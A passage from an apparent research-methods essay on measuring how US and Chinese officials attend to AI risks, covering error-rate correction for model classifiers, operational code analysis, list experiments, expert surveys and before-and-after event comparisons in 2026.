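Here that gives (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02, the correct 2 percent.

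The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the team estimates the two error rates, which it has to do by comparing the model with human coders. The same 6.5 percent would imply a true share of 0.7 percent if specificity were 94 percent, and 3.3 percent if it were 96 percent. To estimate specificity to within one point, the team would need about 1,800 passages that human coders had judged not to mention the concern.

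With too few labels, the result can be useless. In Edwards and colleagues' example, the correction lowered an estimate of HIV prevalence from 5.3 to 2.4 percent, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, because specificity was estimated from only 32 people. The formula can even produce negative shares, as it did in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one dataset had just three labels for estimating specificity.

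The most dangerous shortcut in a two-country study is to use one pair of error rates for both languages. Suppose officials in both countries mention an intelligence explosion in 2 percent of passages, and the model's specificity is 98 percent in English but 95 percent in Chinese. The model would flag 3.6 percent of passages for the United States and 6.5 percent for China. A team that overlooked the difference in specificity would wrongly conclude that Chinese officials talk about the subject nearly twice as much. To avoid this, Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to each group separately, using that group's own error rates.

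For the rarest concerns, it is simpler for people to check every passage the model flags. That means reading 65 passages in 1,000 and discarding the 49 that were flagged wrongly. The model would still miss four real mentions, but people could roughly estimate the number of misses by checking a random sample of the unflagged passages.

### Beliefs that texts can reveal

Operational code analysis is the main established method for inferring leaders' beliefs from what they say. Nathan Leites began it in the early 1950s with a study of the Soviet Politburo, and Alexander George later turned it into a set of questions. Some are about how the leader sees the world, including whether politics is mostly conflict or harmony, how predictable the future is, and how much anyone can control events. Others are about how to act, such as when to take risks and whether threats or rewards work better. Researchers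 now often answer these questions by scoring the verbs in a leader's statements. If the verbs a leader uses for other countries are mostly ones like "threaten" and "punish", the leader probably sees the world as hostile.

*An Operational Code Analysis of China's National Defense White Papers* (2018) applied the method to white papers published between 1998 and 2015 to measure what it calls the core collective beliefs of three generations of leaders. It is a useful precedent because it treats official documents as evidence about the leadership rather than about whoever drafted them.

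A team could do the same with texts on AI, coding whether each government describes the other's AI programme as a threat, how predictable it thinks AI development is, and whether it thinks governments can steer that development. The last two questions are especially useful because they bear on misalignment even when a text doesn't use the word.

Operational code analysis has a serious weakness here because it assumes that leaders' public words reflect their beliefs closely enough to measure, and Chinese statements on AI control may reflect diplomacy instead. Comparing texts for different audiences would help. If Xi describes the rival differently in a speech to officials and a speech to foreigners, at least one of the speeches is a poor guide to his beliefs. However, the summary of his April 2025 speech is very short, so there is little to score. The method could fill some Chinese belief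 cells that would otherwise be marked "empty", but the entries would still be proxies for beliefs.

### Asking sensitive questions

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive opinion without asking any of them to state it. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. People in the first group see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "My government is taking unacceptable risks with AI". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.2, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive one.

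Such experiments have a mixed record in China. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* describes an early one that gave respondents less anonymity than they were promised. Anyone who agrees with every statement, or with none, reveals their answer to the sensitive one. An outsider could also check some of the harmless statements, such as whether the respondent went to a sports match every week. Face-to-face interviewers have also reported that people sometimes count the statements on their fingers.

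The bigger obstacle for studying officials is sample size. Assuming answers typically vary by about one statement, the estimate would have a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points with IST's 111 respondents and about nine with 2,000. No foreign team will recruit 2,000 Chinese officials. List experiments could work in China for larger groups, such as students or engineers at AI companies. Their views are worth knowing but don't represent the government's.

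Forced trade-offs need far fewer people, because each person can answer many of them. Respondents choose between two hypothetical policies. For example, one might give the country a two-year lead in AI with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and the other no lead with a 1 percent chance. The researchers vary the numbers at random and work out how much of one goal people would give up for another. This would fill the ranking column directly and close the gap in IST's survey on how much of America's lead people would give up for safety.

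Researchers could try versions of this in China if they avoid asking respondents to judge the leadership. They might ask respondents to divide scarce computing power among factories, the armed forces, frontier research and safety testing in an unnamed country. Scholars who advise the government and participants in Track II dialogues are the most realistic respondents. Their answers would be closer to official thinking than students' answers, though some would give the official line out of habit or caution.

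Researchers have surveyed Chinese officials before. Meng, Pan and Yang (2017), in *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, ran a survey experiment in China on whether those in power are willing to take up citizens' preferences. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) describe an earlier version of that work as measuring what Chinese officials say they are willing to do. But listening to citizens is a much safer subject than the risk of losing an AI race, and foreign research in China was easier then. Any new survey would need a Chinese partner to lead it and legal advice on foreign involvement, and it would have to keep no record linking answers to names. If the team can't protect the respondents, it should leave the cells empty.

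The Chinese government also runs its own opinion polls. ChinaFile examined procurement notices for such polls from 2016 to early 2022 and found that offices keep many of the results to themselves. The notices can still show what an office wanted to know. A city that pays to ask residents whether AI will take their jobs is probably interested in that question.

Expert estimates are the most practical way to fill the empty Chinese cells. The team would ask 20 or 30 people who deal with Chinese officials to estimate, without conferring, what share of vice-ministers in a given ministry would privately agree with a statement. Each expert would give a best guess and a range.

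The experts may all be repeating the same few speeches and newsletters, in which case their agreement would prove little. Testing specialists on Washington would help the team judge whose estimates to trust. For example, the team could ask them to predict the results of a new round of IST's survey before it appears, then compare their predictions with the results. The team can't check China specialists' estimates this way. It could ask them how they know and give more weight to those who have recently spoken to officials than to those who have only read officials' statements, but this is a weaker safeguard.

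The same exercise could measure misperception. If Chinese experts on America predict that most American practitioners expect to control AGI easily, IST's results on loss of control would show that the prediction is wrong.

### Before and after an event

Events can show what moves a government's attention. In the simplest design, the team measures a concern's share in the weeks before and after a dated event. It then needs a comparison, since attention to all AI risks rose in 2026. For an event like the Hugging Face attack, which both governments heard about, another concern in the same country's texts is a better comparison than the other country. If misalignment's share rose by six points in Congress while misuse's share rose by one, the attack might account for about five points, assuming the two would otherwise have moved together.

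A publication date can make a document look like a response to an event that happened after it was written. TC260 released its third framework two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, but two days is too little time for a committee to write a long bilingual document. Daily statements, such as Foreign Ministry briefings, respond to events much faster than plans do.

China regularly publishes drafts for comment, which allows a neater comparison. According to the zh-ai-community index, the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on human-like AI services on December 27, 2025, and the final rules on April 10, 2026. Both versions have the same author, rank and audience, so changes between them are unusually easy to interpret. But public comments can also cause changes, so the team would have to check whether a new passage was added in response to a complaint from industry.

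To trace the direction of policy over longer periods, researchers could use a trained model like the one Chang and colleagues applied to pairs of Chinese AI directives. Chang and colleagues counted 1,147 expansions and 86 restrictions under Xi, and conclude that China's AI policy has not steadily tightened. These counts are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they seem, because the codebook defines "expansion" to include broader obligations and greater stringency as well as more money. A stricter rule on chatbots and a larger subsidy for them would both count as expansions. A team would have to code support and control separately to determine which way policy had moved.

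The worst problem in 2026 is that five events fell between September 12 and 29: Amodei's call for a slowdown, TC260's third framework, Trump's renaming of AI at the United Nations, the Washington summit and the White House accord. If Chinese texts mention loss of control more often in October, any of the five could be the reason, and no statistical method can separate their effects when the texts appear only monthly.

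When statistics can't separate the effects of two events, the team can sometimes use theory to do so, if the events should have different effects. For example, the announcement of Mythos should have raised attention to misuse, and the attack on Hugging Face should have raised attention to misalignment. The team should write down such predictions before it codes anything. If two events should have caused the same change, the team should report the change for the whole period without attributing it to either event.

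China's draft revision of its list of restricted technology exports, dated October 16, 2026 in the index, might allow a test of this kind. A month later Washington tightened its rules on rented chips, and three days after that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two events are too close together to separate their effects by timing, but the chip rule should make Beijing more likely to tighten the list, and the meeting should make it less likely. If the final list is stricter than the draft, the chip rule probably mattered more to Beijing than the meeting did.
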